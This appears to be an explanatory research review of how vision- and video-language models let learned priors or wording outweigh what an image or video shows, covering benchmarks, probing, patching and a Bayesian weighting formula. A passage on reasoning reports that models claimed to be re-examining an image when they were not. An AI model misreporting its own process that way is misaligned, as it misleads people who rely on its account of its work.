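Suppose a chart ranks mountains by height and an editor swaps the top two. If a model reads unfamiliar charts correctly but still puts Everest first in the edited one, its prior knowledge has probably overridden the chart. If it also misreads unfamiliar charts, poor visual perception is the simpler explanation. This comparison works across a set of questions, but it can't show why a model failed on one particular chart.

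Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *VLind-Bench*, addressed that problem by putting each item through four checks. In each check, the model sees one true and one false statement and must judge both correctly. One item is about a picture of the Statue of Liberty holding a sword:

| Check | What the model receives | Statements to judge | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Knowledge | The ordinary statue | By common sense, it holds a torch (true) or a sword (false) | The model doesn't know the fact |
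| 2. Perception | The statue with a sword | The picture contains the statue (true) or an umbrella (false) | It doesn't recognise the object |
| 3. Willingness | The statue with a sword, and a sentence saying so | According to the sentence, it holds a sword (true) or a torch (false) | It won't contradict common sense even when told to |
| 4. Language prior | The statue with a sword, without the sentence | According to the picture, it holds a sword (true) or a torch (false) | Its prior outweighs the picture |

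The final score is the percentage of items a model passes at the fourth check, counting only those it passed at the first three. This can change how models compare. An older LLaVA model with 13 billion parameters and InstructBLIP with 7 billion both judged about 21% of all the altered pictures correctly. Counting only items that had passed the earlier checks, LLaVA scored 42% and InstructBLIP 15%. These two scores cover different items, because the models did not pass the first three checks on the same ones.

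The perception check is also too easy. A model can pass it by recognising the statue and ruling out an umbrella, even if it can't tell a sword from a torch. If that inability then makes it fail the fourth check, the failure is wrongly attributed to a language prior.

VLind-Bench is now largely solved. In 2024, GPT-4o passed the fourth check on 90% of eligible items. Without the staged checks, it still judged 89% of the altered pictures correctly. GPT-4o did worst on weight, at 61%.

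Altered optical illusions are still difficult for models, and they allow a better control for how well a model sees. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. Someone who knows the illusion can answer "equal" without comparing them. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, CVPR 2026) changed such figures so that the circles or lines really did differ, and added control versions without the misleading surroundings. An answer counted as correct only if the model also answered the reversed question correctly.

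GPT-5 was right on 98% of the original size illusions and 2% of the altered ones, a fall of 96 percentage points. On the controls, which had no illusion to remember, its accuracy fell 40 points, from 100% to 60%. Poor visual perception can account for a fall of 40 points, and the other 56 are good evidence that GPT-5 was recalling the standard answer.

When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5 to judge only by what was visible in the image, its score on the altered size illusions rose to 66%, but its score on the originals dropped from 98% to 14%. The instruction seems to have replaced one default answer with another, because a model that was really comparing the circles would do well on both versions. Sun and colleagues instead take the higher score on the altered illusions as proof that the model could detect the differences all along.

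### Measuring each model against its own prior

VLind-Bench and the five-legged animal tests both rely on the assumption that every model has the same priors. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, found that this is often wrong. They compared the priors of six models and found agreement below 80%. One small Qwen model, asked without an image what colour a dolphin is, favoured "pink", so a photograph of a pink dolphin would not test whether that model can overcome its prior. They also found that models could answer more than 15% of the items in existing tests without the image, in some cases because the question asked what was "unusual" in the picture.

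Their own test, ViSiP-Bench, has 4,500 multiple-choice questions about rare but real scenes, such as a square watermelon. Some of the pictures are photographs and others come from image generators. Each model first answers without the picture, and this blind answer serves as its prior. Ma and colleagues drop the questions that the model gets right blind and ask the rest again with the picture. The main measure is

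prior adherence rate = answers that repeat the blind answer / questions whose blind answer was wrong.

They tested 24 models, including three frontier models from late 2025 and 2026:

| Model | Prior adherence rate | Correct with the picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% | 66% |
| InternVL3.5, 38 billion parameters | 30% | 63% |
| InternVL3.5, 2 billion parameters | 52% | 43% |
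| LLaVA-OneVision, 0.5 billion parameters | 72% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 got 30% of these questions wrong. On 26% of the questions, it repeated the wrong answer it had given without the image, so about 87% of its errors matched its prior. If its errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, about a third would have matched. But this measure doesn't show whether a model perceived the image clearly when it kept its earlier answer.

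Priors about science and mathematics were the hardest to overcome, and those about physical properties were the easiest. In one of the harder pictures, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum. When asked what he wrote, most models gave the correct result, 114.

For open models, Ma and colleagues also measured how far the picture shifts the odds of the correct answer:

visual information gain = log-odds of the correct answer with the picture − log-odds without it.

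This is the logarithm of the last factor in Bayes' rule, which measures the strength of the evidence from the image. It averaged 10.6 for Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, so the image typically multiplied the odds of the correct answer by about 40,000. The model was still right only 51% of the time. Without the image, it must often have given the correct answer a tiny probability, so strong visual evidence only brought the odds to about even.

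Larger models mostly resist their priors better in Ma and colleagues' results, although the paper says they do not. In the InternVL3.5 family, for example, the adherence rate falls at every step from 2 to 38 billion parameters. Vo and colleagues found the opposite on their altered images, where the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the expected wrong answer 68% of the time, compared with 53% for the 7-billion version. On ViSiP-Bench, the 72-billion version repeated its blind answers in 37% of cases and the 7-billion version in 55%. A possible reason for the difference is that most of the altered images require counting small details. A larger model may be little better at this but have a stronger prior for the usual number.

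#### Training on rare but true facts

The proposed remedy, MAPS (Model-Aware Prior Softening), starts by identifying the target model's strongest priors. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a ten-option question about each of many common expectations, and the target model answers them all. Whenever the target model puts more than 90% of its probability on one option, Claude writes 20 sentences about real exceptions to that expectation. The target model then trains on those sentences.

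In Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, MAPS lowered the adherence rate from 43% to 35% and raised accuracy from 51% to 59%. The model's score on the college-level test MMMU-Pro stayed at about 56%. An older method, which penalises answers the model would give without an image, lowered the adherence rate further, to 32%, but also lowered the MMMU-Pro score to 42%. MAPS also lowered the adherence rate in six other models, by 3 to 8 points.

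Why it works is less clear. The training sentences contain no pictures, so they can't have improved the encoder. If they had only weakened the model's language priors, the visual information gain should have stayed the same, but it rose from 10.6 to 18.8. The model apparently learned to give the picture more weight. Some of the improvement may be specific to this test, because Claude Opus 4.7 devised both the scenes in ViSiP-Bench and the training sentences. Ma and colleagues kept the two sets separate, but both reflect the kinds of rare exception that one model generates.

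## Where visual evidence is lost or outweighed inside the model

A vision-language model can call a green banana yellow for several reasons. The encoder may not have captured the green, or the connector may have dropped it. The language model may have received the information but not used it, or used it but given more weight to what the wording suggested. Researchers use a different experiment to identify each cause.

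| Where the evidence fails | Experiment | Result that points there |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder never registers it | Linear probe on the encoder's output | The probe can't tell green from yellow |
| The connector drops it | Probes before and after the connector | The probe works before the connector but not after it |
| The language model doesn't use it | Probes inside the language model, and masking of visual tokens | The probe works, but masking the tokens leaves the answer unchanged |
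| The language model outweighs it | Activation patching, and weakening the image or text step by step | The image shifts the odds, but not enough to change the answer |

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) used the probing part of this scheme. They trained probes on the outputs of the encoder, the connector and the language model, then compared the probes' results with the model's answers.

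### What the encoder and connector pass on

Vision encoders often contain visual information that is missing from the full model's answers. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) examined how well models judge the slant of a textured surface, a task they do badly. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, probes on every layer of the encoder explained more than 99% of the variation in slant, while a probe on the raw patch vectors that enter the first layer explained only 3%. The encoder therefore computes the slant, and the paper locates the failure at the interface between vision and language.

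A failed probe is harder to interpret than a successful one. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probed 14 encoders and retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers to measure how well it would score by chance. Even a chance-level score doesn't prove that the information is absent, because these probes read an average over the whole image, which can hide a detail that occupies a few patches.

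A weak visual encoding does not necessarily cause a wrong answer either. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) disabled parts of the attention mechanism in three models, so that each visual vector held less information about the surrounding parts of the image. The language model largely made up for the loss.

There is little evidence so far that connectors lose visual evidence. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) placed probes before and after the connector in two small models. The probes were at least 99.47% accurate at answering a question about two circles and counting line crossings in a chart. However, these images are very simple, and a system that merges 16 patches into one token, as MiniCPM-V-4.6 does, has more chances to lose small details.

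### What an encoder knows and what the model answers

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) gave vision encoders and the full models built on them the same six tasks. In one task, a photograph has a dot on it, and the goal is to pick which of four dots, labelled A to D, marks the same spot in a second photograph of the scene. To get the encoder's answer, they compared its feature vector at the first dot with its vectors at the other four and picked the most similar. This required no language or training, and of the six tasks, only the depth task needed a small trained network. The full model received the images with a question in words, and then the same question with a blank image.

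The results for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, were as follows:

| Task | Random guessing | Encoder | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in two views of a scene | 25% | 82% | 17% | 25% |
| Same part of two similar objects | 25% | 54% | 23% | 30% |
| Parts with the same function | 25% | 41% | 16% | 15% |
| Which object is closer | 50% | 89% | 65% | 60% |
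| Which picture has the same style | 50% | 68% | 53% | 45% |
| Which object is the odd one out | 25–33% | 60% | 32% | 31% |

The full model scored about the same with a blank image as with the real one. It also favoured the same answer letters in both conditions, which explains how it could score below chance. Accuracy fell in the same way with three other encoders, and in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoder to work with the language model.

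To find where the information was lost, Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison of vectors after the connector and after each layer of the language model. The comparison generally still worked, although for DINOv2 it got sharply worse in the last layer on two tasks. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found an earlier decline. Information about matching points built up after the first third of the layers and then fell steadily.

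Fu and colleagues trained up to ten extra vectors to put before the question. This barely helped, so poor prompts were not the main cause. They then retrained one part of the model at a time. Retraining the language model gave the highest accuracy on most tasks and weakened its preference for certain letters. In the first task in the table, 49% of the answers before retraining would have to change to another letter to match the distribution of correct answers. This figure was 12% after retraining the language model, 36% after retraining the connector, and 50% after retraining the encoder.

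This is strong evidence that the language model was the bottleneck, but the comparison favours the encoder because Fu and colleagues supplied the positions of the dots and the rule for comparing them, whereas the full model had to find the dots, read the labels and work out what to compare. Before retraining, none of the full model's attention heads consistently picked out the marked points, so it may have been unable to find the evidence rather than ignoring it. Sometimes the encoder also failed. SigLIP, another encoder, scored 25% on matching parts by function, no better than guessing.

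*VLMs Need Words* (2026) suggests that visual information may go unused partly because the language model has trouble using visual differences that don't correspond to any word. Models compared things with names much better than things without, even though probes found enough information about the unnamed ones too. Teaching a model made-up names for new shapes closed much of the gap.

### Masking the evidence

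Masking part of the visual input shows whether the answer depends on it. *Seeing without Looking* did this in two ways. One was to delete a random share of the visual tokens after the connector, just before they entered the language model. The other was to black out only the object that the question asked about. The second test measured

margin = log p(yes) − log p(no)

on questions about objects that were really in the photograph. With the original photographs, the average margin was 4.6, which means odds of about 96 to 1 for "yes". Blacking out the object's own pixels reduced the odds to 9 to 1, and blacking out the rectangle around it reduced them to 3 to 1. With the whole image black they were about even.

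The odds of a "yes" answer fell tenfold when the object was blacked out, so the model was clearly using the object's pixels. But "yes" usually remained the more likely answer, so a test that only counted correct answers would have missed most of the change. Some of the remaining support for "yes" could come from the object's outline, which a black silhouette preserves. But when an image editor replaced the object with a different one, the odds were still about 3 to 1 in favor of the original object. The outline can't explain that result, which presumably occurred because the rest of the scene suggested the original object.

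### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another run and checks whether the answer changes. Lietzow and colleagues used it on their pictures of recoloured objects:

1. Show the model a blue strawberry and ask what colour it is here. The model answers "blue". Save the vectors that its components produce at the last position of the input, where the answer forms.
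2. Show the same picture and ask what colour a strawberry usually is. The model answers "red".
3. Run the second question again, but replace one component's vector with the one saved from the first run. The later layers continue from the altered vector.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved from "red" towards "blue".
5. Undo the change and repeat the procedure for every other component and picture, and then in the opposite direction.

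A component can be a whole layer, a single attention head (one of several units in a layer that each compute their own attention weights) or an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each position separately. The measure uses logits, the scores a model gives to tokens before it converts them to probabilities. If D is the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue", then

restoration = (D after patching − D in the receiving run) / (D in the source run − D in the receiving run).

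Suppose D is 4 in the run about the usual colour, −6 in the run about the visible colour, and −1 after patching. The restoration is (−1 − 4) / (−6 − 4) = 0.5, so this one vector accounts for half the difference between the runs. Patching also makes D negative, so the answer changes from "red" to "blue".

In five models, the decision between an object's visible colour and its usual colour formed over 7 to 16 layers in the second half of the network. Patching in the visible colour changed most answers 3 to 19 layers earlier than patching in the usual colour did. Fewer than 5% of the attention heads had a strong effect.

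Patching shows that a component can change an answer, but not that the answer depends on it. To test that, Lietzow and colleagues ablated the heads that promoted the switch, setting their outputs to zero. The models then gave the visible colour in 68% to 96% of the cases where they had correctly given the usual one. Answers about the visible colour changed in only 0.8% to 7.5% of cases. In these models, recalling the usual colour depended on a few late heads, while reporting the visible colour mostly did not. A second set of odd pictures, such as a snowplough clearing sand, gave the same pattern with smaller effects, but this test used only 17 to 33 pictures per model.

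The experiment included only pictures on which the model had answered both questions correctly, so it doesn't show what happens when a prior overrides the question's intent. And because the two runs used different wording, some of the heads may respond to the word "usually" rather than weigh the picture against learned knowledge. As a check, Lietzow and colleagues kept the question the same and changed the object's colour. Ablating the heads they found this way changed 2% to 41% of the answers about the visible colour, so in some models answering from the picture also depends on particular heads.

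### A formula for weighing text against images

Patching shows where a model decides but doesn't predict what it will decide. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, propose a formula that does. They gave four small open models 2,765 questions, each with a picture and a short passage that contradicted it. For example, the picture might show a green traffic light while the passage says that all the lights are red. They blurred the picture in six steps and replaced words in the passage in six steps, which gave 36 combinations. The formula is

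s = π₀ + β_T e_T + β_V e_V

- s is the log-odds of the passage's answer against the picture's answer when the model has both.
- π₀ is the log-odds from the question alone, which is the language prior.
- e_T is how much the passage alone changes those log-odds.
- e_V is how much the picture alone changes them. It is usually negative, because the picture favours the other answer.
- β_T and β_V are the weights the model gives to text and vision.

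If both weights are 1, this is Bayes' rule for two independent pieces of evidence, with logarithms turning the multiplication of odds into addition. If either weight differs from 1, the observer is "biased". Barua and colleagues measured s, π₀, e_T and e_V directly from each model's answer probabilities, so they had to fit only the two weights.

The researchers fitted the weights separately for each model and dataset, minimising the squared error in s across the 11 combinations in which at most one source was degraded. They then used those weights to predict s for new questions in the 25 combinations where both were degraded. The predictions explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in the fourth, Gemma3. A rule that followed the more confident source explained 22 to 35 percentage points less, so the models were blending the two sources. The same weights worked almost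 as well as refitted ones when the researchers blacked out pixels instead of blurring them and made the passages vaguer instead of garbling them.

The formula predicts that the model will shift gradually towards whichever source is less degraded. The speed of the shift depends on the task. With scanned documents, slight blur was enough to move Qwen3.5-4B from the answer in the picture to the answer in the passage, because small print becomes unreadable first.

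#### A worked case

On undegraded questions about real-world scenes, the average values for Qwen3.5-4B were π₀ = −0.102, e_T = 4.768 and e_V = −1.653. The fitted weights were 0.477 for text and 0.707 for vision. The formula gives

s = −0.102 + 0.477 × 4.768 + 0.707 × (−1.653) = 1.00,

which is a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1.00) = 73% for the passage's answer. The model weights vision about one and a half times as heavily as text but still follows the passage, because the passage's evidence is nearly three times as strong.

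| Change to the average case | s | Probability of the passage's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 73% |
| Both weights set to 1 | 3.01 | 95% |
| Passage provides half as much evidence | −0.13 | 47% |
| Picture provides no evidence | 2.17 | 90% |

The passages had an advantage because they stated their answer directly, while the model had to interpret the picture. Given the picture alone, the four models favoured its intended answer in only 69% to 91% of cases. Earlier researchers had described such models as having "blind faith in text". Barua and colleagues attribute most of this reliance on text to stronger textual evidence. GLM-4.6V-Flash and Qwen3.5 both gave vision more weight than text on every dataset.

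The formula describes the models' choices, not the computation that produces them. The test also compared the influence of pictures with that of supplied passages, not with that of what the models had learned in training. For a green banana with no passage, only π₀ and e_V remain, and the experiment did not vary π₀ on its own. When Barua and colleagues let the weight on π₀ vary too, it stayed near 1 for three models but fell to between 0.53 and 0.66 for Qwen3.5, so that model's prior counted for less than Bayes' rule implies.

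### When the picture wins and when the words win

Two of the 2026 studies seem to reach opposite conclusions. In Lietzow and colleagues' experiment, pictures overrode the models' memory. When the five models were asked about an object's usual colour, recolouring the object in the picture cut their accuracy from 92–96% to 17.7–55.7%. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored lowest on the recoloured pictures, and the 7-billion-parameter version scored highest.

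In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found words overriding pictures when models filled in blanks in captions such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach". The picture shows the women playing soccer and some men playing volleyball, but a model may write "volleyball" because the sentence makes that word likely. They also asked the models simpler questions about each picture, in this case whether anyone is playing soccer, whether the women are, and whether the women are playing volleyball.

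One study looked at wrong words that models had guessed without the picture, and compared captions where the model kept the wrong word with captions where the picture corrected it. When the model kept the wrong word, it still recognised the right activity in 64% to 93% of cases and linked it to the right people in 74% to 89%. But it rejected false pairings, such as women with volleyball, in only 16% to 30% of cases, compared with 53% to 61% when the picture had corrected the guess. A general tendency to say "yes" would produce some of this pattern, because "yes" was the right answer to the first two kinds of question and "no" to the last. But it wouldn't easily explain the large difference between the two groups of captions.

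Sometimes a model answered all the simpler questions correctly and still filled in the wrong word. This is the clearest sign that the model perceived the visual evidence but the language prior outweighed it. It was uncommon, since 90% to 98% of completions were right when all the simpler answers were. Accuracy was 2 to 8 points lower when the wording strongly favoured a wrong word, but some of these gaps rest on very few errors. The largest is between one error in 43 captions and ten in 99. Fang and colleagues also found captions where a small rewording, such as changing "holding up to her" to "holding in front of her", could change the model's answer. They selected these captions to show that such cases exist, not to measure how often they occur.

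The difference in tasks can explain both results. A blue strawberry is strong, simple visual evidence, and only the word "usually" indicates that the model should set it aside. On the beach, both sports are visible, so the model has to work out who is playing which, while the rest of the sentence makes volleyball more likely. In the formula, e_V would be large in the first case and smaller in the second. This explanation is plausible but untested, since neither study measured e_V.

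The wording of a prompt may also affect whether a model relies on the image. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Directions*, asked four models which of four regions of a screenshot contained a target, then added a sentence naming an outdated location without changing the image. This overturned 4.1% to 33.5% of previously correct answers, depending on the model and on how confidently the sentence stated the location. In 69% to 99% of these new errors, the models chose the outdated location. An irrelevant sentence overturned only 1.5% to 3.7% of previously correct answers.

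### Does longer reasoning weaken attention to the image?

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) measured attention during this reasoning on four benchmarks. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then fell steadily, while attention to the model's own text kept rising. Larger models had higher peaks. *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) also links longer reasoning to weaker use of the image, but notes that when attention returns to the image, it goes to the relevant regions.

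Attention to the image falls as the text grows, partly because the attention weights in each head add up to 1 and every new token takes a share. If a head spread its attention evenly, 64 visual tokens would receive 64% of it in a sequence of 100 tokens, but only 6% after another 1,000 tokens of reasoning. *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) argues that early visual evidence becomes harder to reuse as the text grows, and cites work in which hallucinations increased as attention to the image fell.

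Less attention to the image doesn't necessarily make an answer worse. Once a model has correctly written that the banana is green, it can rely on that text. But if the text is wrong, the error can go uncorrected, because the model continues from what it wrote without re-examining the image. It may even claim to have done so. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites research in which models said they were re-examining an image when they weren't. Attention is also an imperfect measure of how much a model uses the image. In Lietzow and colleagues' experiment, the important heads in PaliGemma, one of the model families tested, paid about equal attention to the image whether the model reported the visible colour or the remembered one.

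The effect of longer reasoning on accuracy seems to depend on the task. According to *Remember-R1* (2026), it can improve results in mathematics, logic and document understanding even as attention to the image falls. In 2024, reasoning models generally did no better than ordinary ones on the simple shapes in *Vision language models are blind*. When Barua and colleagues let their four models reason for up to 512 tokens about the conflicting passages and pictures, the balance between text and image mostly stayed the same. Among choices that didn't depend on the order of the options, 75% to 82% matched the preference measured without reasoning. A stricter test would remove the visual tokens partway through a long chain of reasoning and check whether the final answer changes.

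## Video questions answered from a single frame or from the wording

A video-language model can use the frames of a video but ignore what changes between them. Suppose someone asks whether a hand is putting a banana into a bowl or taking it out. The model may recognise the hand, banana and bowl in one frame, then choose whichever action its training makes more likely. A blind test, which withholds the video, could miss this problem because the model's answer depends partly on what it sees in the frame.

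### How a video becomes tokens

Most systems process only some of a video's frames, usually taken at equal intervals. A system that takes 64 frames from a ten-minute video gets one about every 9.4 seconds. An event lasting half a second has roughly a 5% chance of appearing in one of them. A single frame of a moving hand also doesn't show which way the hand was going.

The encoder turns the chosen frames into vectors, often one frame at a time, and the connector may then compress them. In V-JEPA-LM, Kim and colleagues reduce 32 frames to 1,024 visual tokens, or 32 per frame. They say other open models average 64 to 256 tokens per frame.

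If the encoder handles each frame separately, playing the video backwards produces the same vectors in the opposite order:

f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(x_N) becomes f(x_N), …, f(x₂), f(x₁),

where f is the encoder and x₁ to x_N are the frames. As Kim and colleagues point out, no single token then holds the direction of time. The language model has to work it out by comparing tokens at different positions in the sequence, and training gives it little reason to do so when one frame is enough to predict the caption.

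### Early evidence that one frame was often enough

Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022), in *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, show a video with the caption "A group of people play kites together on the beach", which almost any frame would support. They trained a model called Singularity on one randomly chosen frame per video, so it could not learn how frames relate to each other. On DiDeMo, a collection of Flickr videos, it ranked the right video first for 53.9% of the text descriptions, compared with 42.8% for CLIP4Clip, which was trained on 64 frames per video. On another collection, MSRVTT, the two models scored about the same, at 41.5% and 42.0%.

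Lei and colleagues tested Singularity with 12 frames per video, or 32 for the longest videos. Their result therefore shows that a model can do well on these datasets without learning about motion, but it does not show that one frame is enough at test time.

In the same year, Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues used an "atemporal probe" to look for the best single frame. According to Lei and colleagues, the probe selects one frame and passes it to a trained image-text model. Its accuracy roughly indicates how much of a benchmark one well-chosen frame can solve.

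Lei and colleagues also proposed a task that depends more on motion, using short clips of everyday actions. The descriptions name the action but not the object, as in "Throwing [something] in the air and catching it", so recognising the object, such as a bunch of keys, doesn't help.

### Single frames, shuffled frames and reversed playback

Later tests often compare the full video with one frame, and the choice of frame matters. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) points out that the opening frame can reveal which of two events came first, and checks its results with a frame from the middle.

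Shuffling a video keeps every frame but destroys their order. If accuracy doesn't fall, the questions probably don't depend on order, although a model can sometimes infer the order from the content, such as ice cubes melting. Reversing a video keeps neighbouring frames together but changes the correct answer to any question about direction. A model that detects direction should score below chance against the original answers, because its answers will match the reversed video.

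Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Time*, applied these controls to MVBench, a popular video benchmark, and to their own alternative, TVBench. Tarsier-34B, the best model they tested on TVBench, had these scores:

| Input | MVBench | TVBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27% | 33% |
| Question without video | 36% | 34% |
| One random frame | 45% | 35% |
| Shuffled video | 61% | 38% |
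| Reversed video | 68% | 27% |
| Normal video | 68% | 56% |

Playing the videos backwards made no difference to scores on MVBench. GPT-4o scored 48% there with one frame and 49% with the whole video. Some questions could be answered from the wording alone. One asked what entertaining thing a dog did, and only one of the four options mentioned a dog. In a counting task, "3" was the right answer to 90 of the 200 questions, and GPT-4o answered "3" 88 times without seeing the videos.

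*Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found similar weaknesses across 115 video benchmarks. On 35 of them, methods given no frames came within five percentage points of Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy with the video. This was true of 34% of benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 and 19% of older ones, possibly because language models now write or refine many of the questions.

Song and colleagues then tested the remaining benchmarks with single frames and shuffled frames. Given one frame, models scored within five points of their full-video result on only 8 of 78 benchmarks. But on the 51 tested with shuffled frames, models kept a median of 96% of their full-video accuracy. Many current benchmarks therefore require several frames, but not in the right order.

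### TVBench, TOMATO and Minimal Video Pairs

TVBench has 2,654 questions in ten tasks, including counting actions, ordering events and judging the direction of movement. Cores and colleagues wrote the questions from fixed templates that reveal little about the answer. For example, they ask whether the amusing part of a video comes at the beginning, middle or end, rather than what the dog did. People scored 94.8% on the benchmark.

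Reversing the videos cut Tarsier-34B's accuracy on the direction task from 48% to 4%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model must have been using the direction shown in the video. But the templates didn't remove every shortcut, since GPT-4o got 62% on a two-option task about the order of actions when given one random frame, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

TOMATO, also from 2024, tests motion more narrowly. A sample TOMATO question in *The Shape of Time* (2026) asks which way a person's hand moved, with options such as "First to the left then to the right". The benchmark also measures how much a model gains from several frames and how much it depends on their order. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), TOMATO showed a 57.3% gap between people and models.

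Minimal Video Pairs applies the matched-pair design to video. It has 55,000 multiple-choice questions about physical events in footage of everyday activities, robots and simulations. Its main measure is pair accuracy, according to *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026). *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports that the best model in 2025 scored 40.2%, well below people.

Kim and colleagues tested small open models on all three benchmarks in 2026, giving each model 32 frames per video:

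| Model | TVBench | TOMATO | Minimal Video Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA-LM, 8B (Qwen3) | 75% | 57% | 58% |
| PLM-8B | 63% | 43% | 49% |
| Molmo2-8B | 64% | 35% | 43% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58% | 37% | 42% |

V-JEPA-LM is their own model. Its training included clips that they had reversed, mirrored or re-timed so that the correct answer changed.

Frontier models do much better on hard video questions. Song and colleagues selected 840 questions that their shortcuts had failed to answer and let several models inspect the videos with software tools. GPT-6 Astra answered 79% correctly, compared with 55% for human volunteers. On questions about time, it scored 84% and the volunteers 68%. Claude Opus 5 scored 57% when given a fixed set of up to 512 frames. On the questions it answered both with fixed frames and with tools, it scored about 20 points higher with tools.

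The best open model scored 19%. This score is low partly because Song and colleagues had discarded questions that two small Qwen models answered correctly in screening.

### The REVEAL stress tests

A low score on these benchmarks doesn't show what a model used instead of the motion. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, designed five tests in which relying on a shortcut leads to a predictable error. They tested 12 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano, though not every model took every test. These are some of the results:

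| Task | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the camera's movement, from six options | 98% | 24% | 14–21% |
| Reject a confident false claim about the video | 90% | 79% | 26–48% |
| Identify the order of steps in a rearranged cooking video | 95% | 69% | 14–25% |
| Recognise that a black video can't answer the question | 100% | 9% | 14–57% |
| Notice an inserted object, a colour shift or noise | 93% | 91% | 10–93% |
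| Notice shuffled frames, cuts or mixed scenes | 97% | 31% | 2–16% |

The cooking test gives the clearest evidence of a language prior. If the video showed someone serving a dish before chopping the vegetables, a model might still say that serving came last. Across the rearranged, black and unrelated videos, 56% to 70% of the models' errors matched the usual recipe. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched it about a third of the time.

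The false-claim test is harder to interpret because Sethuraman and colleagues included no true claims for comparison. A model that tends to agree with everything would look the same as one that gives in to a confident user.

In the remaining test, each frame showed only about 19% of the scene, in vertical strips on a black background, and the following frames showed the rest. People still correctly answered 97% of the questions they had got right on the normal videos. Gemini's accuracy fell from 74% to 8%, even though its interface accepted 24 frames per second.

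As a control, the researchers cut pictures into quarters and showed the quarters either one after another or together in a grid. Gemini scored 40% with the sequence and 76% with the grid, while people scored 84% and 96%. Much of Gemini's difficulty was therefore in combining evidence across frames.

#### Clips with a key action cut out

Sethuraman and colleagues also removed a key action from each of 100 first-person videos and asked models to describe only what was visible, in one sentence. If a clip shows someone holding an egg and then a fried egg in a pan, a model might report that the person cracked the egg. In a separate multiple-choice version, models had to identify the correct sequence of actions despite the gap.

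| | Sequence correct | Description with nothing added |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 38% |
| GPT-5-nano | 64% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32% | 18% |

Gemini's descriptions failed for 62% of clips, but these failures include smaller additions as well as filled-in actions. GPT-4o-mini judged the descriptions under instructions to be "maximally strict" and had to fail any that contained extra detail, including an inferred intention or a transition between actions. Running the same judge on descriptions of the uncut videos would show how many failures the cut caused.

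#### Stronger wording, weaker use of the video

Another experiment varied how strongly the prompt suggested an answer while the video stayed the same. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Sethuraman and colleagues measured the share of attention on the video when the model produced its first token. They also compared the model's probabilities for that token with the real video and with a black one, using the KL divergence:

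KL(real‖black) = Σ p(token | real video) × log [p(token | real video) / p(token | black video)],

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. A value of zero means that replacing the video with a black one changes nothing.

| Wording | KL, real against black | Attention on the video |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.27 | 24.6% |
| Weak suggestion | 2.06 | 21.6% |
| Strong suggestion | 2.24 | 20.1% |
| Assertive | 0.48 | 11.8% |

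Attention falls at every step. The KL divergence falls overall but rises slightly between the weak and strong suggestions, although Sethuraman and colleagues describe both declines as steady. When they replaced the real video with random noise, the divergence was 1.98 with neutral wording and 0.10 with assertive wording. They conclude that under assertive wording the video does "no causal work at all".

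That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The example neutral prompt is an open question about what is happening, while the biased one is a multiple-choice question that lists a recipe's steps in order. A multiple-choice question leaves fewer plausible first tokens, which could lower the divergence even if the model used the video just as much. A longer prompt also takes a larger share of attention. The experiment covered only one model, with 7 billion parameters, so it can't show that the same happens inside Gemini or GPT-5-nano.

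### Three reasons a model may not use motion

The question may not require motion, the sampled frames may not show it, or the model may fail to use motion that they do show. The following checks help to tell these cases apart:

| Cause | With more frames | With the video reversed | For a person who sees only the sampled frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question needs no motion | Accuracy barely changes | The answer stays the same and is still right | The question is answerable, often from one frame |
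| The sampling missed the motion | Accuracy rises | The answer may not change | The question is unanswerable |
| The model ignored visible motion | Accuracy barely changes | The answer stays the same but is now wrong | The question is answerable |

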